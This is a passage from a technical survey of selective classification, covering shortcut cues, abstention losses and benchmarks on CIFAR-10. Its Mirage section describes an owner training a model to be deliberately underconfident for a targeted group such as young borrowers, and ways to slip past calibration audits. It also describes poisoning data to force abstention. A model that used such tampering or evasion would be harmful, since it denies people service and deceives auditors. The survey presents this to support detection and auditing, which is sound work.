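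The user must set a minimum for the share of new pictures on which the two rules differ. If this minimum exceeds the true share, the program forces the heads to disagree on pictures where they should agree. The loss on held-out data tends to rise when that happens, which gives some guidance, but Daniels and colleagues describe their rule for interpreting this signal as somewhat ad hoc. The heads can also learn to disagree over a feature unrelated to both the cue and the task.

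They also tested the method on the standard version of Waterbirds, in which a few labelled birds appear on unusual backgrounds. With the minimum set at 0.5, one head was right about the bird in 92.8% of the pictures and the other was right about the background in 90.7%. Worst-group accuracy for the birds was 70.9%, compared with 51.1% for an ordinary network, but it dropped to 53.9% when the minimum was 0.1.

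Daniels and colleagues suggest that using all the heads together could give better estimates of uncertainty, but they report no risk-coverage results. Suppose that half the new pictures show birds on unusual backgrounds, and that one head recognizes birds perfectly while the other recognizes backgrounds perfectly. The heads disagree on every unusual picture, so abstaining whenever they disagree eliminates errors but reduces coverage to 50%. A user who knew which head recognized birds could use it alone and answer everything correctly. Disagreement is therefore most useful while nobody knows which head follows the intended rule. Labels for a few pictures on which the heads differ could settle that question, and abstention is a good way to find such pictures because it passes them to a person.

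### Training on counterexamples

When the cue is known, the network can be corrected more directly. Zhang and colleagues returned to the network that had learned to associate a small patch with automobiles. To measure how much it depended on the patch, they added the patch to test pictures of other classes and counted how often the prediction changed. It changed for 33.5% of the pictures, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without the patch.

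Training then continued on a mixture of pictures. Half were patched pictures of other classes with their true labels, such as a patched ship labelled "ship", and half were automobiles without the patch. A control group of networks received the same pictures and labels without any patches, to separate the effect of the counterexamples from that of extra training.

The share of changed predictions fell from 0.335 to about 0.101 with the patched counterexamples and to about 0.248 in the control. The counterexamples did better in all five runs. Accuracy on automobiles rose from 48.3% to 80.5%, presumably in part because the unpatched automobiles taught the network that a missing patch doesn't rule out an automobile.

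The remaining 0.101 is still about eight times the rate of the network trained without the patch. In the correction data, every patched picture belongs to another class and every automobile lacks the patch, so a network trained on this mixture for long enough could learn to treat the patch as a sign of "not an automobile". Zhang and colleagues gave the same training to networks that had never depended on the patch and saw no clear sign of a new dependence, so their short correction seems to have avoided this problem. Including some patched automobiles would remove the correlation.

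The correction may also be easy to undo. In Park and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with uninformative textures were right on 30.5% of conflicting pictures. This fell to 4.7% after one epoch on data where the texture was a strong cue again, and to zero after 48 epochs. Anyone who retrains a corrected network on new data therefore has to include the counterexamples or test for the cue again afterwards.

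## Uncertainty planted on purpose to turn people away, and how an audit can find it

A misleading cue lets wrong answers past a confidence threshold. The opposite fault, low confidence in right answers, makes a classifier decline inputs it could have handled, and its owner may even want this. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a lender that wants to avoid a certain group of applicants. Openly refusing them could attract a regulator's attention. If the lender's model gives low confidence for these applicants, the lender can send them into a slow review or keep demanding documents until many give up, while recording few rejections.

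Ordinary confidence thresholds can affect groups unequally without anyone intending it, but here the model's owner causes the uncertainty on purpose. Outsiders can tamper with abstention too. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz showed in 2023 that attackers can poison training data so that many inputs trigger abstention. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes an attacker who controls the input picture, has access to the model's weights and can reverse the model's confidence signal without changing its answer. A dishonest owner needs neither attack, because the owner controls the training.

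### Low confidence in the right answer

Rabanser and colleagues call their demonstration Mirage. It takes a finished network whose confidence matches its accuracy and trains it further. For inputs outside the chosen group, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. For inputs inside it, the loss is lowest when the probabilities are nearly equal, with a small surplus $\varepsilon$ on the correct class. With $C$ classes, the target probability for the correct class is

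$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}$$

and each other class gets $(1-\varepsilon)/C$. For a loan model with two classes and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the targets are 60% and 40%.

The correct class still has the highest probability, so the network's answers hardly change. An auditor who measures accuracy, whether for everyone or just for the targeted group, will find nothing unusual. But if the lender declines whenever the highest probability is below 80%, it will decline nearly everyone in the group.

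In honest abstention, by contrast, low confidence goes with a high error rate. Rabanser's doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which includes the work on Mirage, lists several ordinary reasons why a classifier struggles to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, including labels that nobody could predict, a network that is too simple, and inputs that have changed since training. The smudged pictures with random labels are an example of the first.

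Under Chow's rule, with a rejection cost of 0.2 and an error cost of 1, a calibrated network should abstain when its confidence is 60%. If a network reports 60% confidence but is actually correct 95% of the time, answering has an expected loss of only 0.05, so each abstention adds 0.15 on average.

### The gap that an auditor can measure

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are correct. If the network is right 95% of the time in a group but its confidence there is 60%, it is underconfident, with a calibration gap of 35 points. An auditor can look for this underconfidence as a trace of planted uncertainty.

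The audit uses labelled examples called the reference set. It sorts them into bins by confidence and compares the accuracy with the average confidence in each bin. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which weights each bin's gap by the share of examples in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{N_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Suppose the reference set has 10,000 examples, of which 200 belong to the targeted group. If a bin contains only these 200, it shows the full gap of 35 points, but they add only 0.7 points to the ECE. If the bin also contains 400 other examples for which 60% confidence is accurate, the network is right about 190 + 240 = 430 of the 600, or 71.7%, and the bin's gap shrinks to 11.7 points. An auditor who suspects that a particular group is affected can avoid this dilution by measuring the gap for that group alone.

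### Willows, white men and home improvement loans

Rabanser and colleagues tested Mirage on five data sets, each with its own target group:

- artificial points in three classes, with a small rectangle inside one class as the target
- CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes merged into 20 broader ones, where the target was willows within the class of trees
- UTKFace, a collection of face photographs sorted into ten-year age bands, where the target was white men
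- Credit, where the network predicts whether a borrower will repay and the target was people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan
- Adult, where the network predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 and the target was married people in professional jobs

The target confidence in the table follows from the formula above. The last two columns are in percentage points.

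| Data | Group's share of the data | Accuracy in the group, before and after | Target confidence | Gap in the targeted bin, after | ECE, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | 5.31% | 100%, 100% | 43% | 37.2 | 3.3, 9.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.00% | 91.98%, 92.15% | 19% | 58.5 | 6.6, 18.2 |
| UTKFace | 22.92% | 61.68%, 61.75% | 22% | 32.9 | 6.7, 17.3 |
| Credit | 2.16% | 93.61%, 93.73% | 60% | 11.4 | 0.9, 2.9 |
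| Adult | 8.39% | 76.32%, 76.25% | 55% | 9.2 | 1.1, 2.3 |

Accuracy within the groups changed by less than 0.2 points, and overall accuracy by less than 0.1. A calibrated network's average confidence roughly equals its accuracy, so the intended drop in confidence was roughly 34 points for the borrowers and 73 for the willows. The measured gaps in the targeted bins are smaller, as expected if those bins also contain untargeted examples. If the other people in the Credit bin had calibrated scores, the targeted borrowers made up about a third of it.

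In every experiment, the plot of accuracy against confidence showed a clear anomaly near the targeted confidence level. This is good evidence that planted uncertainty is detectable, but an audit needs a tolerance to decide whether a network passes or fails. Rabanser and colleagues suggest an ECE of 1 to 3 points as a realistic allowance for calibration error in untampered networks. However, a fixed limit on the ECE is a poor detector, because at 3 points the tampered Credit and Adult networks would both pass, while the untampered networks for the other three data sets would fail.

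Their protocol applies the tolerance to each bin instead, which would catch all five tampered networks. But accuracy measured on a small bin is noisy. If a bin holds 100 examples and the network's 60% confidence is exactly right, the measured accuracy will still be off by more than 3 points about half the time. The researchers advise auditors to account for this sampling error and to first measure how large ordinary networks' errors are. They do not give a false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how well the test separates honest networks from tampered ones.

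Willows are 1% of the CIFAR-100 test pictures and can account for only about one point of ECE, yet the ECE rose by 11.6 points. Most of the rise must come from other pictures, so the extra training apparently disturbed the network's confidence well beyond the willows. The gap of 58.5 points in the targeted bin is much better evidence than the rise in ECE that the audit detected the planted uncertainty.

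An owner could try to avoid detection by lowering confidence less. On Credit, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced the gap in the targeted bin from 11.4 to 4.2 points. It also raised the overlap between the group's confidence scores and everyone else's from 0.12 to 0.49, so a threshold that declined the group would also decline many other customers. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ removes the surplus on the correct class. Accuracy on willows then fell from 92% to 6%, which an ordinary accuracy test would catch. These effects limit the owner's choice of $\varepsilon$, though a moderate value may still get past a lenient auditor.

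### Proving which model the auditor tested

A dishonest lender could show the auditor a clean model and use a different one on its customers. Handing over the model would make this harder, but lenders usually want to keep their models secret. Rabanser and colleagues solve this with two cryptographic tools. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: it fixes the model's weights without revealing them. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else. The audit then has four steps:

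1. The provider commits to its model.
2. For each reference example, the provider proves that the reported probabilities came from the committed model.
3. Inside the proof, the program adds up three numbers for each bin: the examples $N_b$, their total confidence $S_b$ and the correct answers $R_b$.
4. It checks that $|R_b - S_b| \le \alpha N_b$ in every bin, where $\alpha$ is the tolerance, and reveals only whether the model passed.

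If every bin passes, the ECE is also at most $\alpha$, because it is a weighted average of the gaps.

The commitment also connects the audit to later use. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a full procedure in which the company sends each customer a proof that the answer came from the model it committed to. A company that switched models could not produce this proof.

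An audit needs the calibration test as well as proof that the network ran correctly. Rabanser and colleagues prove that anyone can extend a standard network with units that recognize a chosen range of inputs and shift the class scores there, leaving all other outputs unchanged. The extended network produces the planted uncertainty every time it runs correctly. A proof that the owner trained the network honestly would address the cause more directly, but such proofs are feasible only for simple models.

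The audit's running time and communication depend heavily on the size of the network. On a laptop, the proof took 0.42 seconds per example for Credit, or about an hour for the 9,000 examples in the reference set. For UTKFace, the researchers estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per example, which comes to 18 days and about 6 terabytes for 4,741 examples. The audit is practical for a small model that scores loan applications, but for image networks it would need a much smaller reference set or many computers.

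### The reference set has to contain the affected people

The auditor cannot measure the gap for the targeted group if the reference set contains nobody from it. Rabanser and colleagues tested this by removing a growing share of the group from the reference data, and detection became less reliable on every data set. Even with the whole group removed, the networks were slightly underconfident, probably because the lowered confidence spread to similar inputs, but this would be weak evidence for an accusation.

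Their main answer is to have the auditor supply the reference set, so that the provider cannot leave out the people it mistreats. They accept that collecting fresh data may be expensive, and that a provider could supply the data itself where there is less conflict of interest, as in a hospital's own quality checks. The auditor then has to trust that the data are representative. They also suggest testing on several reference sets from different periods and populations. None of these measures guarantees coverage, and they list this gap first among the limitations of their method.

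However, an audit can work with a small number of affected people. Suppose the auditor has 20 borrowers from the targeted group, and the network reports 60% confidence for each but gets 19 right. A network with a true accuracy of 60% would do at least this well only about once in 1,900 attempts. If the group makes up 2.16% of the data, a random sample of roughly 930 borrowers would contain about 20 of its members. It is harder to know which 20 to group together, because a lender can define its target by an unusual combination of age, credit score and loan purpose.

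The provider must also not know the reference examples before it commits to a model. Luck and colleagues showed that a provider with this knowledge could obtain a certificate for over 99% accuracy on the audit data while its model was right less than 30% of the time on fresh data from the same source. They conclude that the test data must be independent of the model and its training data, which rules out well-known public collections and makes it risky to use the same test set twice. For fairness audits, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, instead require the provider to label a large set of inputs without learning which of them the auditor will use, so the provider would have to falsify far more answers to hide unfair treatment.

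### Failing without bad intent, and passing despite harm

A model can fail the audit even if nobody planted uncertainty in it. Rabanser and colleagues assume that the provider had calibrated its model beforehand, but models can be badly calibrated by accident. An honest owner of one of the newer, underconfident image networks that Hekler and colleagues studied could fail just by not correcting the network's confidence scores. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat a failure as a reason to investigate further. An investigator could check whether the underconfidence is concentrated in one group of inputs, which is harder to explain as an accident than underconfidence across most inputs.

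A model can also pass the calibration test and still treat people badly. If a lender has few records for some group, its model may be wrong about 40% of that group and report 60% confidence. That confidence matches the model's accuracy, so the test finds no problem, even if the lender could have collected better data. The researchers note that an owner could also create uncertainty by corrupting the training data, though this is harder to control and may lower accuracy. If accuracy does fall, a calibration test could miss the harm, but comparing accuracy between groups might reveal it, so the two tests work best together.

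The published audit also covers only networks that decline when their highest class probability is too low. In a network with an abstention class, an owner could label a group's training examples "abstain". The probabilities of the real classes, rescaled to add up to one, might still match the network's accuracy, so the calibration test could show no gap. To detect this, an auditor would have to take the most probable real class for each person the network declined and check how often it was correct.

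## Three networks trained to reject, compared with a confidence threshold

A trained reject output makes a network harder to audit than a plain threshold does, so it should offer some benefit, most obviously fewer errors at the same coverage. Papers from 2019 and 2020 claimed this benefit for three methods trained on ordinary data with clean labels, whereas the deep abstaining classifier was designed for data with wrong labels. The papers tested all three methods on CIFAR-10 and compared them with the softmax response.

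### SelectiveNet: one network for each coverage

In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) took up the question of how to train the classifier and the selection function together, which they had left open in 2017. They argue that if a network will answer only 70% of its inputs, its training should focus on those inputs rather than the other 30%. They compare this to an exam with one question on each of ten topics, where students must answer any five. A student who prepares only the five easiest topics will probably do better than one who studies all ten.

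SelectiveNet has a shared body of layers followed by three output heads. The prediction head gives class probabilities. The selection head gives a single number $g(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the network answers when this number is high enough. The auxiliary head also predicts the class, but only during training. Let $\ell_i$ be the cross-entropy of the prediction head on training picture $i$, $\bar g$ the average of $g$ over the pictures, and $\kappa$ the target coverage. The loss for the first two heads is

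$$L_{\text{select}} = \frac{\sum_i g(x_i)\,\ell_i}{\sum_i g(x_i)} + \lambda\,\max(0,\ \kappa-\bar g)^2$$

The fraction is the selective risk, with cross-entropy in place of errors and soft decisions in place of hard ones. The second term penalizes coverage below the target, and Geifman and El-Yaniv set $\lambda$ to 32. Suppose four pictures have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.1, which average 0.6. Declining the fourth lowers the fraction to 0.1 and the coverage to 75%. With a 75% target there is no penalty, so the total loss falls from 0.6 to 0.1. With a 90% target the penalty is $32 \times 0.15^2 = 0.72$, which brings the total to 0.82, so declining the fourth picture altogether is worse than answering it.

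The full loss is half $L_{\text{select}}$ and half the ordinary cross-entropy of the auxiliary head on every picture. Without the auxiliary head, the network would settle on a subset of the pictures before it had learned useful features and then overfit to that subset.

The coverage on new pictures missed the target. A SelectiveNet trained for 70% answered 77.3% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, and one trained for 95% answered 91.0%. A softmax threshold chosen on the training pictures missed by an average of 12.0 points, compared with 3.6 for SelectiveNet, presumably because a network is more confident on pictures it has trained on. Choosing the threshold on separate pictures corrects both methods, and these pictures need no labels because coverage doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. With 5,000 such pictures, the bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv use puts the true coverage within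 1.9 points of the target with 95% probability. They calibrated SelectiveNet this way before comparing errors.

To see whether a separate network for each coverage is worth training, they also took networks trained for one coverage and moved the threshold to reach another. At 70% coverage, the network trained for 70% had an error of 0.32%, while the one trained for 90% had 0.51%. But at 80% coverage, the network trained for 90% did slightly better (0.79%) than the one trained for 80% (0.86%). The exam argument seems to hold when the two coverages are far apart and to matter little when they are close.

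### Deep Gamblers: keeping part of the stake

A user of SelectiveNet who changes the target a good deal has to train again. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, wanted a single network that works at any coverage, and borrowed their loss from the theory of betting. A gambler with one unit of money bets $s_i$ on each horse $i$ and keeps $s_{\text{abstain}}$. If horse $y$ wins, the bet on it pays $o$ times the stake, so the gambler ends with $o\,s_y + s_{\text{abstain}}$. Over many races these amounts multiply, so the best strategy maximizes the average of their logarithm. In a classifier, the horses are the classes, the bets are the softmax outputs, and the money kept back is the output of an abstention class. Dividing by $o$ changes the loss only by a constant and gives

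$$L = -\log\left(s_y + \frac{s_{\text{abstain}}}{o}\right)$$

With nothing on abstention, this is ordinary cross-entropy.

When should an ideal network put everything on abstention? Let $p_i$ be the true probability of class $i$, and start with the whole stake kept back, so that $s_{\text{abstain}}=1$. Now move a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ to class $i$. If $i$ is the true class, the logarithm rises by $\varepsilon(o-1)$, and otherwise it falls by $\varepsilon$. The average change is

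$$p_i\,\varepsilon(o-1)-(1-p_i)\,\varepsilon=\varepsilon\,(o\,p_i-1)$$

Moving a small part of the bet from full abstention to class $i$ raises the average logarithm only if $p_i$ is greater than $1/o$. Because the average logarithm is a concave function of the bets, if no small move away from full abstention raises it, no larger move can. So an ideal network puts everything on abstention exactly when no class has a probability above $1/o$.

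This is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of $c=1-1/o$, so a payoff of 1.25 corresponds to a cost of 0.2, and a payoff of 2 to a cost of 0.5. Liu and colleagues prove that only payoffs between 1 and the number of classes $m$ are of interest. The gambler should never bet if the payoff is below 1, and betting equally on every horse always makes money if it is above $m$. Chow's rule has the same upper limit, since $o=m$ gives a cost of $1-1/m$, the error rate of a random guess.

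When $o=2$ and the most probable class has a probability $p$ above 0.5, the ideal network puts $2p-1$ on that class, $2(1-p)$ on abstention and nothing on the other classes.

| Probability of the top class | Output for that class | Output for abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The abstention output is twice the risk of an error, so it ranks inputs in the same order as Chow's rule. The cut-off depends on how the user reads the outputs. It is $p=0.5$ if the user declines only when the entire output is on abstention, and $p=0.75$ if the user declines whenever abstention is the largest output. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) accepts an answer if $o$ times its output exceeds the abstention output, which puts the cut-off at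 $p=2/3$. Liu and colleagues instead use validation images to choose a threshold that gives the coverage they want.

Above $o=2$ the ranking goes wrong. If the payoff is 2.2 and a picture is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, with no other possibility, betting half on each returns 1.1 whichever is correct. The ideal network's abstention output is therefore 0, although its answer will be wrong half the time. For a picture that is a cat with probability 0.7, with the other 0.3 spread evenly over nine classes, the same calculation gives an abstention output of 0.55. Thresholding that output would therefore reject the safer picture and accept the riskier one. Liu and colleagues searched payoffs from 2 to 9.8 on CIFAR-10 and found their best single network at 2.2. A real network won't follow the ideal solution exactly, but the loss does not reward abstaining on an even choice between two classes.

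Low payoffs also caused a training problem on CIFAR-10, where networks trained with $o$ below 6.3 ended up abstaining on every input. The derivation suggests that this happens because an untrained network gives each of the ten classes a probability of about 0.1, which is below $1/o$ for any payoff under 10. Liu and colleagues therefore used ordinary cross-entropy for the first 100 epochs whenever the payoff was below 6.3.

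### Self-adaptive training: targets that follow the network

The gambler's loss never tells the network which pictures deserve abstention. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, take that signal from the network's own predictions. Each training picture has a target $t$ for its labelled class, which starts at 1. After a number of ordinary epochs (60 by default), the program moves the target towards the network's current output once per epoch. Whatever the label loses goes to the abstention class:

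$$t \leftarrow 0.9\,t+0.1\,s_y, \qquad L=-t\log s_y-(1-t)\log s_{\text{abstain}}$$

If the network keeps giving a picture's label a probability of 0.2, the target falls to 0.48 after ten epochs and 0.30 after twenty, and the network increasingly learns to abstain on that picture.

The more predictable a label is, the more of its weight it keeps. Suppose the network cannot tell certain pictures apart, and a share $\pi$ of them have a particular label. If its outputs track the targets, the best output for that label is $\pi t$, so each epoch multiplies the label's weight $t$ by $0.9+0.1\pi$. After 50 epochs, a label that all the pictures share still has its full weight. A label that 90% of them share has 61% left, one that half of them share has 8%, and one drawn at random from ten classes has less than 1%. The loss has no payoff or rejection cost, so how readily the network abstains depends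 instead on how long the updates continue.

This works only if the updates begin before the network memorizes its labels, because the output for a memorized label is near 1 and its target no longer changes. Huang and colleagues varied the starting epoch in a version without an abstention class, on CIFAR-10 with 40% random labels. Accuracy was 89.6% when the updates began after 20 epochs, 92.6% after 60 and 88.8% after 100. Starting too early lowers accuracy because the network's first predictions are poor. With a well-chosen starting epoch, the method is effective at cleaning noisy data. At 80% random labels, the version without an abstention class reached 78.6%, against 74.8% for filtering with the deep abstaining classifier, and it needed only one round of training.

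### Four sets of errors on CIFAR-10

The table gives each method's error rate on the CIFAR-10 test images it answered. All the networks are VGG-16 networks. Liu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues took the figures for competing methods from the earlier papers, so the softmax column comes from the ordinary networks that Geifman and El-Yaniv trained. SelectiveNet's entry at full coverage also comes from those networks.

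| Coverage | Softmax response | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers ($o=2.2$) | Self-adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% | 6.05% |
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% | 3.49% | 3.37% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% | 1.93% |
| 85% | 1.78% | 1.43% | 1.09% | 1.15% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% | 0.66% | 0.67% |
| 75% | 0.63% | 0.48% | 0.52% | 0.44% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% | 0.43% | 0.34% |

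The trained methods make fewer errors than the softmax response in nearly every row where the network declines anything. At 80% coverage, Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training make over a third fewer. The advantage shrinks at lower coverage, where few errors are left. At 70%, SelectiveNet makes about seven fewer errors per 10,000 test pictures than the softmax response, and Deep Gamblers does no better than it. The differences between the last two columns are mostly within the reported spreads. For Deep Gamblers, Liu and colleagues estimated those spreads from networks with neighbouring payoffs, such as 6.3, 6.5 and 6.7, rather than from repeated runs.

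However, the last two networks were already more accurate when they answered everything (first row). To see how much of the lead comes from choosing the right pictures to decline, we can convert the rates into errors per 10,000 pictures and count how many each method removes.

| Method | Errors when answering all | Removed by declining 500 | Removed by declining 1,000 | Removed by declining 2,000 |
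|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 679 | 247 | 419 | 595 |
| Deep Gamblers | 612 | 280 | 415 | 559 |
| Self-adaptive training | 605 | 285 | 431 | 551 |

On CIFAR-10, most of Deep Gamblers' improvement over the softmax response was there before the network declined any pictures. It started with 67 fewer errors. With 500 pictures declined, it had removed 34 more errors than the softmax response, about a third of its lead at that point. With 1,000 declined, it had removed four fewer, which left it 63 errors ahead.

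The result was different for pictures of house numbers. Deep Gamblers had a slightly higher error than the ordinary network at full coverage (3.24% against 3.21%) but a lower one at 90% coverage (0.76% against 0.89%), so it must have ranked the pictures better. This doesn't show that the abstention output was responsible, because the same network's class probabilities might have ranked them equally well.

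A later comparison was less favourable to the trained networks. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020), which introduced the method that MaskTune was later compared with, plots coverage on CIFAR-10 against error rate. One-sided prediction outperformed both SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers throughout. It also outperformed the softmax response, except at error rates close to that of an ordinary classifier. In that range, the softmax response must have done at least as well as both networks trained to reject. The researchers had their own method to promote, but this result doesn't favour it. The result also suggests that the lower full-coverage error of Deep Gamblers in the table depends on how the networks were trained and tuned.

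### A better classifier, or a better way to select?

To separate the two explanations, one can train a network with a reject output and then select its answers twice, once by that output and once by the softmax response. Liu and colleagues did this on a small scale with a network that reads handwritten digits, and found that the two scores rejected almost exactly the same pictures. They concluded that their method worked because the network had learned a better internal representation, in which the classes lay further apart, and that the learned rejection score was not the main reason.

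Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, turned this into a general criticism. They argue that methods with a selection head or an abstention output succeed because their classifier generalizes better, and that the selection mechanisms contribute nothing to this success. They recommend selecting by the classifier's own scores instead. They report that this beat the trained reject outputs by a significant margin, at every coverage and on every data set they tried, with no additional computation. In practice, this means training the network with a reject output, then ignoring that output and applying a threshold to the class probabilities.

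Liu and colleagues suggest that a reject output improves the classifier because a suitable payoff makes the network learn more from pictures it classifies with high confidence and less from the rest. The slope of the gambler's loss supports this. In the example used earlier for the NotWrong loss, with 0.8 on abstention and 0.02 on each of ten classes, a payoff of 2 gives the labelled class a slope of only 0.028, against 0.9 for ordinary cross-entropy. A picture the network cannot learn should therefore distort its features much less.

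There are also plausible reasons for the reject output to select badly. In Deep Gamblers, it ignores an even split between two classes once the payoff exceeds 2. In SelectiveNet, the selection head learns from the training images, but it has few mistakes to learn from because a large network eventually classifies nearly all of them correctly. Class probabilities are simpler to learn, and every label provides a useful training signal for them.

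Feng and colleagues also add a term to the loss, inspired by semi-supervised learning, in which a network learns partly from unlabelled examples. The term is based on the entropy of the network's output, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability:

$$L_{\text{new}}=L+\beta\,H(s), \qquad H(s)=-\sum_i s_i\log s_i$$

Outputs of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 have an entropy of about 0.83, and outputs of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have about 0.39. Minimizing the sum therefore pushes the network toward more confident outputs. With two classes, cross-entropy as the main loss and $\beta=0.1$ for illustration, the best output for pictures whose labels split 90 to 10 moves from 0.90 to about 0.92, while for an even split it stays at 0.5. The entropy term widens the gap in confidence between clear and ambiguous pictures without changing their order, so any gain in selection must come from its effect on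 the features of a real network. Feng and colleagues used this term with selection by class scores and reported the best results to that date.

Their finding removes the reason for trusting the trained reject output over the same network's class probabilities. It does not justify returning to an ordinarily trained network with a threshold on its softmax response, which across the comparisons above usually did worse than the networks trained to reject.

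### Which losses provably lead to the best rule

Theorists ask what a loss would achieve with unlimited data. The goal is to minimize the average cost in Chow's problem, but this cost jumps between values as the network's decision changes, so training in small steps cannot minimize it directly. Training instead uses a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the true cost.

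Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, study a classifier together with a separate rejector, a function $r(x)$ that lets the classifier answer when it is positive. A natural surrogate for training the two at once is, in its simplest form,

$$L=\ell\,e^{r}+c\,e^{-r}$$

where $\ell$ is a loss for the classifier. If $\bar\ell$ is the average of $\ell$ on inputs of some kind, the best rejector there is $r=\tfrac12\log(c/\bar\ell)$. This is positive when $\bar\ell$ is less than $c$, so the classifier answers when its average loss is low enough. Chow's rule says that it should answer when its probability of error is below $c$. The two agree only if the lowest achievable $\bar\ell$ depends on nothing but the probability of the top class.

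Cross-entropy fails this test when there are more than two classes. For a picture equally likely to be a cat or a dog, the lowest average cross-entropy is 0.69. For one that is a cat with probability 0.6 and otherwise equally likely to be any of nine other classes, it is 1.55. The second picture is safer to answer, but a rejector trained with cross-entropy would decline it first. Mao and colleagues prove that no surrogate of this form is consistent, in their strong sense, if its classifier loss fails the test. The deep abstaining classifier also weighs cross-entropy against a penalty, so it should have the same problem.

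The problem doesn't arise with two classes, because the probability of one class determines that of the other. An earlier theory for two classes was therefore hard to extend, and other researchers had listed the extension as an open question. Mao and colleagues answer it with three losses that meet the condition. The simplest is the mean absolute error, $\ell=1-s_y$. Its lowest average is $1-\max_i p_i$, which is the risk in Chow's rule. The other two are versions of the hinge and margin losses, which depend on the gap between the score of the right class and the scores of the others. The proofs assume that the classifier and the rejector come from families flexible enough to produce any score on any input, as ordinary neural networks are.

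These results come with explicit bounds. For the mean absolute error with $n$ classes, and with no restriction on the functions that the network can represent, a surrogate loss within $t$ of its minimum guarantees a true cost within

$$\max(2n\sqrt t,\ n\,t)$$

of its own minimum. With ten classes and $t=0.0001$, the guarantee is 0.2, as large as the whole rejection cost in Chow's rule with $c=0.2$. The margin loss does better, with a guarantee of 0.02 at the same $t$. The bounds establish that training leads to the right place, but they say little about how close a real network will get. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that all three losses are awkward to use. The mean absolute error is hard to optimize, their hinge loss needs a constraint that doesn't fit the softmax, and the margin loss isn't convex.

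Losses for an extra class can be consistent too. Mao and colleagues credit the first to Mozannar and Sontag (2020), who built it from cross-entropy. For a constant rejection cost, it amounts to

$$L=-\log s_y-(1-c)\log s_{\text{abstain}}$$

In effect, every training picture appears a second time with the label "abstain" and a weight of $1-c$. The ideal outputs are $p_i/(2-c)$ for the real classes and $(1-c)/(2-c)$ for abstention, so abstention is the largest output exactly when no class has a probability above $1-c$. At $c=0.2$, the ideal abstention output is 0.44. A picture whose top class has a probability of 0.7 gets 0.39 for that class, so the network abstains, while one with a top probability of 0.85 gets 0.47, so the network answers. Since the ideal abstention output is the same for every picture, all the information about risk is in the class outputs, which agrees with Feng and colleagues'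 advice on how to select.

An extra class for abstention can still be a handicap for simple models. In a counterexample by Mao and colleagues, a straight line divides a disc into a part where labels are random and a part where a second straight line separates the classes perfectly. A linear classifier with a linear rejector solves this exactly, but a linear classifier with a linear score for abstention cannot. The abstention score would have to exceed the larger of the two class scores only where labels are random, and the larger of two linear scores has a kink that a linear score cannot reproduce. A deep network can produce such a kink, so the example matters less for the networks in this section.

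The most practical result separates the two stages. The program first trains a classifier $h$ with ordinary cross-entropy and leaves it fixed. It then trains only the rejector, with the loss

$$\mathbf 1[h(x)\ne y]\;e^{r}+c\,e^{-r}$$

where the first factor is 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 otherwise. If the classifier is wrong on inputs of some kind with probability $e$, the best rejector lets it answer exactly when $e$ is less than $c$. This is the right decision even for a poor classifier with misleading confidence scores. The guarantee covers any first-stage loss that is consistent for ordinary classification, including cross-entropy, and several choices for the rejector's function. It needs the true count of errors in the first term, and may fail if a smoother loss replaces it. Mao's thesis also develops a two-stage version for networks with an extra class.

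With ideal training, a softmax threshold also gives Chow's rule, so consistency alone is not a reason to choose either a trained rejector or a threshold. The theoretical argument for the rejector is that real classifiers are often badly calibrated. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers, Mao and colleagues found that their two-stage loss consistently beat the best extra-class losses, while their single-stage loss did about as well as those. Because their baselines were extra-class losses, these results don't show how a softmax threshold would have compared.

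The two-stage method also needs the classifier to make mistakes that the rejector can learn from. A large network that has fitted its training pictures perfectly makes none on them, so the first term of the rejector's loss is zero and the rejector learns to accept everything. Training the rejector on labelled pictures that the classifier has not seen solves this. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two related methods that train the classifier on half of the data and use the other half to estimate where it goes wrong, but warns that the classifier may perform worse when data are scarce.

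## Large comparisons of rejection methods, and the dispute over how to score them

Most comparisons so far tested a few methods on a few image data sets, and the researchers who ran them had usually developed one of the methods. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, by Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, compares 18 methods on 44 data sets, 20 of images and 24 of tabular records from fields such as finance and healthcare. It reports that no earlier comparison covered more than seven methods or ten data sets.

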